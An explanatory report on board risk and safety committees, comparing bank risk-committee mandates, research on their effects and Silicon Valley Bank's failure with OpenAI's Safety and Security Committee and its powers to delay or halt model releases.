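# Board risk and safety committees overseeing AI development

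## Boards, committees and the decision to release an AI model

A board risk or safety committee is a small group of company directors who check how management handles the dangers of the company's products. Regulators commonly require banks to have one. Frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, have started to set up similar committees. The best known is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. How much such a committee can do about a dangerous model depends largely on ordinary company law, which applies to AI developers much as it does to other manufacturers.

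### What directors do and what managers do

In most companies, shareholders elect the board of directors, which is responsible for the company as a whole. Management consists of the chief executive and other officers, who work there full time and whom the board can dismiss. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, which governs a large share of big American companies, requires the business to be managed "by or under the direction of" the board. In practice, executives nearly always run it under the board's direction. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide to its corporate law, directors set long-term strategy, hire and fire executives, and monitor whether senior managers follow the company's legal compliance policies.

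The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, also states in its corporate governance principles that the board should set the company's risk appetite, meaning the types and degree of risk the company will accept in pursuit of its goals. This task matters a good deal for AI. Managers then work within the limit the board sets. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) divides responsibility in the same way in its rules for listed companies. The chief executive and senior management assess and manage risk, while directors discuss the policies that govern how they do it.

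Directors stay out of daily operations partly because most of them have other jobs and meet only a handful of times a year, and a company with two sets of bosses would struggle to function. They also need some distance from a decision to judge it, which they lose if they make it themselves. Some countries formally separate oversight from management, with a supervisory board that has no executives above a management board made up entirely of executives. American companies have a single board, on which the chief executive usually has a seat.

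Delaware courts will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turns out badly, if a majority of the directors have no conflict of interest and they act in good faith and with due care. Directors breach the duty of care only if they are grossly negligent. A board that reads the reports, asks questions and then allows the release of a risky product has in most cases broken no duty to shareholders, so the strength of a company's oversight depends mostly on how the company designs it.

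OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines this as a for-profit company whose certificate of incorporation names at least one specific public benefit for it to promote. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests with that benefit and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects.

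### Committees and their charters

A board committee is a group of directors to whom the full board delegates a defined part of its work. Boards usually delegate so that a few directors can specialise in a subject and spend more time on it than the full board could. They also do it to avoid conflicts of interest. Executives should not have the last word on their own pay or on the accounts by which others judge them, so boards give those subjects to directors from outside management. However, directors who are not on a committee may stop paying attention to its subject. The OECD asks boards to make sure that all directors can get the relevant information.

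Board committees vary widely in how much power they have. Under the Delaware Code, a committee may use all the powers of the board, as far as the board's resolution or the company's bylaws allow, but it cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that the statute reserves for a shareholder vote. The OECD describes a more limited role, in which committees monitor and advise and the full board remains responsible for decisions unless the law provides otherwise. The two are compatible because a board can delegate its powers and still be responsible for how the committee uses them. A committee's name is therefore a poor guide to its power, since one safety committee might be able to block a product launch while another might only be able to advise on it.

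A committee's charter is the written document that sets its purpose, members, powers and reporting duties. The NYSE requires companies fully subject to its committee rules to have charters for their audit, pay and nominating committees and to post them online. Each charter must state the committee's purpose and responsibilities and provide for a yearly evaluation of its performance. Charters for the pay and nominating committees must also cover members' qualifications, how members are appointed and removed, how the committee operates and how it reports to the board. The NYSE has no such rule for risk or safety committees, so a company that creates one voluntarily is fairly free to decide what its charter says.

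The exchange's rules are also the usual starting point for defining an independent director, meaning someone who is not an executive and has no tie to the company likely to bias their judgement. The board must find that the director has no material relationship with the company. Disqualifying facts include a job at the company within the last three years, more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period (excluding directors' fees), or a current job at a firm whose trade with the company exceeds $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater. Owning even a large amount of stock does not disqualify a director, because the exchange is concerned with closeness to management. This test makes sense for overseeing accounts but is less reassuring for overseeing safety, because a director whose wealth grows with every launch can still pass it.

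### Audit committees and risk committees

An audit committee oversees a company's accounts. The NYSE requires listed companies to have one with at least three members. All must be independent and able to read financial statements, or willing to learn quickly, and at least one must have expertise in accounting or financial management. The committee meets separately with management, internal auditors and outside auditors, so that people can report problems without their boss present. It must also discuss the company's policies on risk.

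A risk committee oversees how a company measures, limits and controls its risks. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that boards typically assign risk to a single committee, either the audit committee or a risk committee. The OECD sees some value in separating the two, since companies now worry about many non-financial risks and audit committees have enough to do.

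An audit committee can check a company's figures against accounting standards and get an outside firm's opinion on them, but there is no agreed standard for how dangerous an AI model is, and no established profession of auditors to apply one.

The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and suitably chosen experts. According to *The Delaware Way*, directors should still review critically what managers tell them. Some reliance is unavoidable because directors won't rerun a safety team's tests, but the legal protection also weakens their incentive to look for what a report leaves out.

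### Safety frameworks

There is no common standard, and each developer writes its own safety framework, which is a published set of rules for testing models for severe risks and for what must follow. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

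Most safety frameworks at AI companies use an if-then rule. If tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. In a made-up example from Campos and colleagues, a company whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must reach a stated level of security to keep the yearly risk of around $500 million in economic damage below 1%. If it cannot reach that level, it has to stop development until it can. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. That count predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally.

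Safety frameworks have some legal weight. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one that also covers internal use of their models, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must submit one to the AI Office. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write that it is still unclear what would count as a violation in California. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from older high-risk industries.

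The twelve companies' published documents had a median score of 18%. Ten companies got at least half marks for their rules on how managers reach a go/no-go decision, but only three got more than 10% for oversight by a board risk committee. The scores cover only published text, so a company with good internal practices but a thin document scores badly. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. If the board's job is to set the risk appetite and hold managers to it, most of these boards appear to be working without a written limit, at least a public one.

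### One model, from training to release

Suppose a developer plans a model larger than its last one. Months before training starts, managers decide how much computing power to use. They also use scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size and training, to guess which thresholds it will cross. Campos and colleagues recommend that companies do most of their risk work at this stage, because strong security takes a long time to build and no one is under pressure from a launch date yet. A board committee can also step in at the lowest cost then, because the company has not yet spent the money. Directors can ask what happens if the safeguards are not ready in time and have the answer recorded.

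A safety team that tests a model at set intervals during training might find, halfway through, that the model is better than forecast at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that its score has passed the company's threshold. The board's committee can act on this only if someone tells it. A rule that every crossing must be reported to the committee's chair within two days would work, but a slide in next quarter's board papers would come too late. If the directors have the power to halt training, they could stop the run until the safeguards are adequate. Waiting for the release decision is not always safe, because thieves can steal an unfinished model, and Campos and colleagues warn that developers could lose control of a system during training.

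The finished model goes first to the company's own engineers. This internal deployment is easy to overlook because it involves no launch. A committee whose charter mentions only "release" has no clear authority over it.

The safety team writes up what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Filters block most attempts to use it for hacking, but outside testers get around them in an afternoon. With launch nine days away, an internal advisory group of senior technical staff reads the reports and recommends releasing the model only to vetted security firms until the filters improve. Some companies would also want a safety case at this point, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

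Campos and colleagues argue that the people who advise should not be the people who decide, because otherwise deadlines tend to determine the decision. Even with separate advisers, the advice may not be binding. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's advisory group the highest mark of the twelve, but the company's leaders can still decide without its participation. A board committee can help by reading the recommendation in the advisers' own words, with any dissent attached, because from management's summary alone it would mostly learn what management thought of the advice.

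The chief executive weighs all this against a rival's launch and chooses a full release, with a promise to fix the filters soon. The committee's options now depend on its decision right, meaning its recognised power over the decision. If it has a right to be informed, the company only has to tell it about the release. If it has a right to be consulted, it can object, but the chief executive can go ahead anyway. If it has a right to approve, the company cannot release the model until the directors agree. A right to halt is weaker than a right to approve, because the model goes out on schedule unless the directors act, even if they are travelling, undecided or still reading.

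After release, the company watches for misuse, and customers connect the model to new tools that make it more capable than the version the safety team tested. A committee with the right to reverse a decision could order the model's withdrawal, but this power is probably less useful than it sounds. Customers will have built products on the model by then, and if the company has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), nobody can take them back.

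To stop that release in time, the committee would have needed a clear mandate covering training and internal use as well as the launch, and decision rights that went beyond being informed. Its members would have needed enough independence to oppose a chief executive who wanted to release the model, and enough expertise to understand why it matters that filters fail in an afternoon. They would also have needed to receive information before the decision, unedited by management, and to have time to read it, which nine days may not have allowed.

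## Risk committees that banks must have

Large American banks have had to keep a board risk committee for more than a decade. The rules cover several things that the directors facing a launch in nine days would have needed, including a written mandate, an independent chair, a member who knows the subject and regular reports from someone other than the chief executive. Economists have had time to check whether the requirement made banks safer.

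### Why lawmakers wanted them

During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, big banks lost huge sums on American mortgages and securities based on them, and governments rescued many of the banks with public money. Bank directors often had little idea how large their banks' exposure was. A commission set up by Congress concluded in 2011 that failures of governance and risk management at many of the largest institutions were a key cause of the crisis.

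Banks already had audit committees to oversee their accounts, but accounts mostly describe the past, and a bank can report record profits the year before its positions ruin it. Lawmakers hoped that a committee responsible only for risk would look ahead.

Shareholders keep the gains from a bank's risky strategy and can lose only what they invested, while depositors, other banks and taxpayers may have to bear any further losses. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, also supervises bank holding companies, the companies that own banks. In the *Executive Summary* of its review of a later bank failure, it wrote that the objectives of boards and managers are "not perfectly aligned with those of the public".

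Congress required the committees in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, its main response to the financial crisis. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that they know of no evidence or economic theory from that time showing that compulsory committees would benefit shareholders or make the financial system more stable.

### What the rules require

Section 165(h) of the act required publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a risk committee, with a deadline of July 2015. Those with $50 billion or more also had to appoint a chief risk officer, who oversees risk across the whole bank, by January 2015. In May 2018 Congress raised the committee threshold to $50 billion. That was still the threshold in July 2026, according to *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)* in the eCFR, the government's continuously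 updated text of federal rules. Some medium-sized banks that set up a committee under the original law are no longer required to have one.

The Federal Reserve set out the details in Regulation YY, which carries out this part of the act. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023), the committee must have a written charter approved by the full board and must report directly to the board. Risk must be its only function, so the audit committee cannot double as the risk committee. It approves and periodically reviews the bank's risk-management policies and oversees how the bank applies them worldwide. It must meet at least quarterly and keep full records, including of its decisions.

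The chair cannot have worked for the bank in the last three years, or be a close relative of anyone who was an executive officer in that time, and must pass the kind of independence test that stock exchanges use. At least one member must have experience managing risk at large, complex financial firms. There are no other minimum requirements for members, so the chair could be both the committee's only expert and its only director who passes the independence test.

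The chief risk officer must report directly to both the committee and the chief executive, and must send the committee reports on emerging risks and weaknesses in risk management at least quarterly. The officer's pay must be consistent with providing an objective assessment of the bank's risks. The direct reporting line is probably the most useful part of the rule, because it lets the officer talk to directors without the chief executive's permission.

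The committee has the right to approve the policies and to be informed about what happens under them. The rule does not require it to approve individual loans or trades.

A growing bank has about two years to prepare, because the rules apply from the first day of the ninth quarter after its average assets reach $50 billion. At $100 billion, the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) imposes the same committee duties but sets stricter standards for other matters, such as whether the bank could pay its depositors in a panic.

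Britain had already taken a less binding step in 2009, when Sir David Walker's government-commissioned review of bank governance recommended that the largest listed banks and life insurers set up a board risk committee separate from the audit committee.

Article 76 of the European Union's 2013 Capital Requirements Directive requires a risk committee at institutions that are significant in size, organisation and complexity, but sets no threshold in euros. Every member must be a non-executive director who knows enough to understand and monitor the bank's risk strategy, so the European rule on membership is stricter than the American one. Directors determine the amount, format and frequency of the risk information they receive. The committee advises the full board, which remains responsible for risk.

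### When a committee is worth having

Stulz and colleagues first consider why a board would want a risk committee if it weren't required to have one. Directors rely on numbers that managers supply. At a bank that lends mostly to households and small firms, the important numbers, such as how many loans have gone bad, are already in the accounts, and the audit committee checks them.

A bank that trades derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, needs forward-looking measures of risk. A common one is value at risk, the largest loss the bank expects at a given level of confidence. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $50 million at 99% confidence, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. Accounting rules don't govern how banks calculate such figures, so some directors have to make sure the figures are reliable and cover the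 risks that matter. This takes more time and expertise than a full board usually has.

A committee also has drawbacks. Other directors may lose interest in its subject, and its members have less time for other work and can form a clique that keeps information from the rest of the board. Stulz and colleagues therefore expect the benefits of a committee to outweigh the drawbacks at large and complex banks, especially those with little capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. A bank with more capital can survive more mistakes, so it has less need of a committee to catch them.

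Their data for 2006, before any mandate, broadly fit this account. Of the 61 banks in the sample with more than $10 billion in assets, 24 had a risk committee. Across the whole sample, banks with committees were larger and more complex and had less capital relative to their risks.

Stulz and colleagues also tested whether powerful chief executives keep risk committees off their boards. They measured that power by the share of directors who had joined since the chief executive took over. Banks with a higher share were less likely to have a committee, but the link was significant only in the model that included every control.

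In this theory, a good committee should reduce excessive risk, meaning risk for which the bank does not earn enough, but it won't necessarily make the bank less risky. Directors who trust the bank's measurements may let it take more risk, and a bank can lose a lot of money while its systems work as intended. Stulz and colleagues measure whether a bank earns enough for its risk with the Sharpe ratio, a share's return above the risk-free interest rate divided by its volatility. This definition takes the shareholders' point of view, and a risk can earn shareholders a good return while still being a bad bargain for people outside the bank who would bear part of the loss.

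### Did the mandate make banks safer?

Comparing banks that have risk committees with banks that do not can mislead, because the two groups differ in other ways. Suppose a committee cuts a bank's risk by a tenth, but only banks that start out a third riskier than the rest set one up. With committees, those banks would still be a fifth riskier than the others, so a simple comparison would make the committees look harmful. This selection bias can also make committees look more effective than they are, because a cautious board may both set up a committee and turn down bad loans.

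A mandate avoids part of this problem because banks don't choose whether to have a committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compares two groups of banks covered by Dodd-Frank's mandate. It measures how risk changed at banks that had no committee when the law passed and later set one up, then subtracts the change at banks that already had one. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out the effects of other parts of Dodd-Frank, such as its stress tests, if they affected both groups equally.

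They also used a regression discontinuity design, which compared banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold, using only those with between $3 billion and $17 billion in assets. Banks just above the threshold should be much like those just below it, apart from the legal duty to have a committee.

The main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. Another was tail risk, the risk of rare, very large losses, measured as the average return on the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

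The final version of the study used data from 2005 to 2018 and tried 120 variations of the test, covering both committees and chief risk officers. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that risk fell significantly in 3% of the variations and rose significantly in 14%, while the other 83% showed no clear effect. It concludes that the mandate made no difference to bank risk. The 2019 draft found that banks became less risky after the law passed, but not because of committees or chief risk officers.

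The 14% is little cause for alarm, since the 120 variations reuse the same banks and so are far from independent. The 2019 draft found few signs of added risk, and these were weak and linked to the appointment of chief risk officers.

The study is also limited because it measures the effect on reluctant banks. *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), a summary from Drexel University's LeBow College of Business, points out that the banks that benefit from a committee may already have had one. The 2019 draft also excluded banks that failed or were acquired. Preventing failure is much of the point of a risk committee, so excluding failed banks removes some of the most important evidence.

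Stulz and colleagues studied publicly traded American banks from 2003 to 2018, with a sample that shrank from 475 banks to 206. The share with a risk committee rose from 5% to 71%. Among banks above $10 billion, it was 20% in 2003 and over 90% from 2014 onward.

The first test compared how large banks with and without a risk committee in 2006 fared in 2007 and 2008. Those with a committee were no less volatile, had no less tail risk and made no fewer bad loans, and their return on assets was lower. With only 77 observations, though, the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

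They then compared large banks before and after they set up a committee, treating committees set up before 2010 as voluntary and later ones as required by the law. Banks that the law forced to set up a committee showed no significant change in risk, losses or performance. At banks that did so voluntarily, tail risk fell, but ordinary share-price volatility rose, and stock returns and return on equity fell.

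The paper's abstract describes the voluntary adopters as having "lower risk", which is a generous summary of mixed results. Their worst days became milder, but their shares became more volatile overall. A supervisor who mainly fears a collapse would care more about the worst days. An earlier draft, as summarised by Stulz, found no evidence that banks with committees had less risk or performed better, so the favourable finding depends on how the sample is split.

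Stulz and colleagues measured risk committee members' knowledge of risk by the share who had outside experience on a risk committee, outside experience as a finance chief or treasurer, or a master's degree in business or finance, excluding anyone who also sat on the audit committee. Among banks that had adopted a risk committee voluntarily, those with a higher share had fewer nonperforming loans (loans on which borrowers have fallen behind) and a higher Sharpe ratio.

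The coefficient for nonperforming loans was −0.005, so going from no experts to a committee that was half experts would cut these loans by 0.25% of the bank's assets. That is half the 2006 average of 0.5% at banks with risk committees. At banks that the law forced to adopt a committee, more expertise went with higher loan losses and higher profits. The higher profits may have been the reward for taking more risk.

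One reason for caution is that counting anyone with an MBA as a risk expert is a loose definition. The 2010 dividing line is also crude. By 2018 more than half of the banks below $10 billion had a risk committee although the law did not require one, so some large banks in the "forced" group would probably have set one up anyway. Selection bias also remains. Comparing a bank with its own past removes the effect of its permanent features, but if a new chief executive tightened lending and created a committee in the same year, the committee would still look effective.

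Older research also suggests that the strength of a bank's risk oversight matters more than whether it has a chief risk officer or a risk committee. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of the strength of banks' risk management between 1994 and 2009 from six measures of the chief risk officer's role and the committee that oversaw risk, such as its members' financial expertise and how often it met. Banks with higher scores had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans. The index mostly captured how strong these arrangements were, because Ellul and Yerramilli counted any committee that oversaw risk and defined chief risk officer so broadly that every bank in the sample had one by 2008. Balasubramanyan and colleagues see their own result as complementing this one.

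Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better stock returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. This fits the idea that the reporting line is the useful part of the American rule.

Other researchers are more sceptical. Hines and Peters (2015) studied financial institutions that voluntarily formed risk committees between 1994 and 2008 and judged the committees' effect largely symbolic. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that hiring a chief risk officer led banks to use more derivatives. They attributed this to moral licensing, the tendency to feel freer to act less responsibly after doing something responsible. Managers at an AI company could plausibly react to a new safety committee in the same way.

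### What committee chairs say they do

Statistics cannot show what happens in a committee's meetings, so in 2017 one member of the Stulz team interviewed 19 chairs of risk committees at American financial institutions, 14 of them at banks. The interviews averaged more than two hours.

All 18 who answered the question said they dealt mainly with the chief risk officer. Several stressed that the officer had to feel able to phone them early with bad news. None of the chairs whose boards had formed a committee because of Dodd-Frank would give the work back to the audit committee if the law changed. Stulz and colleagues conclude that the committees actively monitor management rather than simply rubber-stamping its proposals.

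However, the chairs reported that their committees rarely disagreed with management over risk policy, giving an average answer of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. This could mean that managers bring sensible proposals after talking to the chair, or that the committee rarely challenges them. The interviews cannot show which is true, because a chair who approves everything is unlikely to tell a researcher so.

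The committees' chairs said that, on average, 54% of meeting time went on regulatory matters, such as preparing for an inspection or dealing with the results of the last one. This was most pronounced at large banks that had to take stress tests.

Stulz and colleagues also had two AI models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify the 14 bank transcripts. In every transcript that addressed the subject, the committee's chair or members talked to the chief risk officer without the chief executive, and about more than the agenda. The models disagreed on whether committees left enough time for new risks. One answered yes for 38% of the transcripts with clear evidence, and the other for 75%.

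### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. According to the Federal Reserve, its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as start-ups deposited the money they had raised, and it invested most of these deposits in long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, the securities lost value and customers began to withdraw their money.

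On March 8, 2023, the company announced that it was booking a $1.8 billion loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to ask for over $100 billion more the day after. The actual and expected withdrawals together equaled about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on March 10, when the bank's parent had about $212 billion in assets.

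SVB had the risk committee that the law required, and it looked strong on paper. Fortune (2023) reported that it had seven members, including the board chair and the chairs of the board's other committees, and could hire, evaluate and dismiss the chief risk officer. It also met often enough that a shareholder lawyer remarked on it in Insurance Journal's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023).

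Examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and the state regulator had already told the board, in a letter dated May 31, 2022, that the committee was not doing its job. The Federal Reserve published the letter after the collapse. The examiners found that the committee had never met the chief risk officer without other managers present, and that it relied heavily on the chief executive to judge that officer's performance. It received limited and inconsistent reports and did not press managers for better ones. The board also lacked members with experience of managing risk at a large bank. Clifford Rossi, a former Citigroup risk officer, noted the committee's apparent lack of risk expertise too, in ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023).

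The bank had no chief risk officer by the time of the letter. Supervisors and the bank had concluded that its last one lacked the experience for a bank of that size, according to *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, another chapter of the Federal Reserve's review. The officer left in April 2022, and the search for a successor lasted until December. A group of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran risk management until then. Supervisors could have cited the vacancy as a violation of Regulation YY, but decided not to because the bank was looking for a replacement.

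The bank also changed how it measured its risks. It had broken its own long-term limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, the month the chief risk officer left, it dealt with the breach by changing its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits. From July it repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a wave of withdrawals, and managers switched to less conservative assumptions for those tests too.

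The Federal Reserve found that managers' updates to the board did not properly highlight the problem until November 2022. The directors were partly to blame, since they had chosen risk measures that showed them little of the bank's weaknesses. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, not on any measure of risk. One director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth.

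A witness before the House oversight committee argued in *JRN Testimony re SVB Supervision* (2023) that examiners had concentrated on compliance and governance and neglected the financial risks that caused the bank to fail. The argument has some merit. The May 2022 letter is almost entirely about committees, reporting lines and audit plans, and supervisors did not issue a formal finding about the bank's interest-rate modelling until November.

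The Federal Reserve's reviewers found a similar flaw in the bank's papers, which seemed to focus more on complying with the rules or answering supervisors' findings than on managing the bank's actual risks. A committee could easily make the same mistake if it spends half its meetings on regulators' requests, as the chairs interviewed said theirs did.

SVB's failure shows that a bank can have the required risk committee, hold plenty of meetings and still fail on the risk the committee was there to watch. It does not show that risk committees are useless, because no one can say how SVB would have done with a better one. A capable chief risk officer with a direct line to an expert committee might well have told directors in April 2022 that the bank had fixed a breach by changing an assumption.

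### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer could easily copy much of the bank model. It could give the committee a charter, an independent chair, and members who understand the technology. It could also appoint a senior officer for safety risk who reports to both the committee and the chief executive. SVB's experience suggests some details that Regulation YY leaves out. The committee should routinely meet this officer alone, judge the officer's performance itself, and have a plan in case the post falls vacant.

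Changes to how risk is measured deserve the same attention. A bank that breaks a limit can get back within it by changing its model of deposits, and a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold can similarly redefine the threshold or the test. There may be good technical reasons for the change, but the committee should have to approve it and should see the result under both the old and new rules.

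California's SB 53 does not require a board committee, so American developers that set one up are more like the banks that adopted committees voluntarily. Those banks had the better results when committee members had relevant expertise. As with those banks, if developers with committees turn out to have fewer accidents, the reason may be that more careful companies were more likely to create committees. Economists could study hundreds of banks over 16 years, but only about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks, too few for a test like the one on Dodd-Frank.

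Banks also have risk figures that directors can check against events. No rulebook fixes how to calculate value at risk, but a bank whose losses exceed its 99% figure on ten days out of a hundred knows that its model is wrong. Bad loans eventually show up in the accounts. If an AI company's committee is told that an AI model could help a novice make a biological weapon, it has no comparable record to check the claim against, and waiting for one would mean waiting for the harm the committee is supposed to prevent.

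Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors mistakenly treated its strong profits, and the fact that nothing had gone wrong yet, as making up for its weak risk management. Directors of AI companies could just as easily take a run of launches without a disaster as proof that their safeguards work.

Capital absorbs some of the losses that a bank's risk committee fails to prevent. The largest American banks must hold an extra buffer because their failure would do the most damage, and the Federal Reserve (2026) proposed in March to improve how it measures that risk. A buffer works because a bank's losses are in money, but no reserve could make up for the deaths from an engineered pandemic. The reasoning of Stulz and colleagues implies that a company without a buffer has the most to gain from a strong committee. However, their argument concerns shareholders' losses, and much of the harm from an AI model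 would fall on other people, so a committee that faithfully served shareholders could still accept too much risk.

Banks have resident supervisors. At the end of 2022, the Federal Reserve had 15 full-time staff on its supervision team for Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). They could read internal documents, lower the bank's ratings and write to its directors about their committee's failings. No government agency has a comparable team at an AI developer, and outside testers mostly get access by agreement with the company, so an AI committee as passive as SVB's could go unnoticed until something went wrong.

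Supervision does not guarantee that a bank will fix its problems. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Officials had spent more than seven months drafting an agreement to make it fix the problems, but they never delivered it. An AI committee would at least have more of its time free for the risks themselves than a bank's committee does.

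The quarterly meetings that bank rules require would be too infrequent for an AI developer. A bank's loan book usually changes over months or years, although the final run on SVB took two days. A developer can launch a model between two meetings, so the committee's charter would have to specify which events require the chair to call a meeting immediately.

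## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to give advice, although no law required the company to set up a board committee of the kind large banks must have. Within eighteen months the committee had, at least on paper, the power to stop the company from releasing a model. The documents that define this power are still private, and most of what the public knows about its use comes from the committee chair's testimony in a lawsuit.

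### Ninety days to review the safeguards

The board announced the committee on May 28, 2024, just after the company started training its next frontier model. OpenAI (2024) said the committee would advise the full board on important safety and security decisions. It had 90 days to evaluate the company's safeguards and propose improvements. The board would then review the proposals and publish the ones it adopted, as far as security allowed.

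Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor, who chaired both it and the board, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five employees were also members: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Six of the nine members therefore worked for the company, and several were reviewing safeguards that their own teams ran. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined the committee in June when he became a director.

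Earlier in May, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the safety researcher Jan Leike had left OpenAI. Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". Fortune (2024) noted that, after such criticism, Altman's role on the committee could come under scrutiny. A chief executive who helps write the board's safety advice can influence what the directors hear about his own decisions. Having the heads of the technical teams on the committee probably saved time in a short review, but it was a poor arrangement for oversight.

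### The power to delay a release

OpenAI published the outcome on September 16, 2024, three weeks after the 90 days ran out. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) made the SSC an "independent Board oversight committee". Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. The announcement did not mention Altman. The next day, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that he had left the committee. Taylor and the five employees were no longer listed as members either.

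Company leaders would now brief the committee on safety evaluations of major models, and it would receive regular reports on models before and after release. The committee would oversee launches with the full board and could delay a release until the company addressed safety concerns. It had already reviewed the criteria and test results for o1, then a new model.

Banks' risk committees need no say over individual loans or trades, but OpenAI's committee gained one over individual products.

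In its announcement, OpenAI gave the authority to delay a model to the committee "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether the committee could do this by itself. If it needed the board's agreement, Altman would still have had a vote as a director. It was also unclear who would decide that a concern had been dealt with. If managers decided, they could end a delay themselves.

### Why two attorneys general became involved

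OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. It later added a commercial company, which the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning this company into a public benefit corporation that would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

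Not For Private Gain is a campaign by lawyers, policy advocates and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the restructuring. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the December plan left the nonprofit no control beyond the rights of a minority shareholder. Under that plan, the SSC would have had nothing to oversee if it had stayed with the nonprofit.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in the plan because state attorneys general supervise charities. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would control the new corporation, OpenAI Group. The Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors.

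After a review lasting more than a year, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced on October 28, 2025 that she would not object to OpenAI's recapitalization. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the SSC as "a critical decision maker" and lists keeping the committee with the nonprofit among OpenAI's commitments. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained almost the same promises in a memorandum dated October 27.

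### Clause 9 and the right to approve

Clause 9 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes the SSC a committee of the Foundation, not the Group. The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission and the public, while directors of a public benefit corporation, such as the Group, normally have to balance its mission against shareholders' interests.

Clause 8 removes much of this difference on safety and security, where the Group's directors may consider only the mission. This rule is in the Group's certificate of incorporation, so it would apply even if the committee belonged to the Group. The committee's position in the nonprofit matters more for outside supervision. The attorneys general can examine how a charity's directors use their powers, but have much less say over the board of an ordinary company.

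Clause 9 defines the committee's authority by referring to a "Unanimous Written Consent" of the nonprofit's board dated September 15, 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the new committee. A written consent lets a board act without a meeting if every director agrees, so Altman must have agreed to it.

The clause quotes only one phrase from this document. The committee's authority includes "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and the companies it controls, in developing and deploying models. OpenAI's announcement the next day described the committee's responsibilities similarly. But authority to oversee and review a process does not necessarily include the right to make decisions about it.

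The clause also provides for a contract between the Foundation and the Group. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit controlled the commercial company's management and could tell it what to do. The Group now has its own board, so the Foundation's committee needs a legal basis for giving it orders. The contract is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security.

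The "effective" approval right in clause 9 could be a formal veto or a weaker arrangement that usually works like one, such as a practice of waiting when the committee objects.

The right must also be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", but outsiders don't know what that practice was. If managers used to ask the committee to sign off on every major model, the contract should preserve a veto. If they briefed the committee and went ahead unless someone objected, it may preserve only a right to object. A judge would probably need the committee's records from before October 2025 to tell which.

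OpenAI must promptly give the contract, and any material amendment, to the California attorney general. The public has not seen the contract. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contractual right, including whether it was still in place.

### Clause 11 and the power to halt

Clause 11 authorizes the committee to require mitigation measures (steps that reduce a model's risk), up to and including halting the model's release. The committee can do so even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

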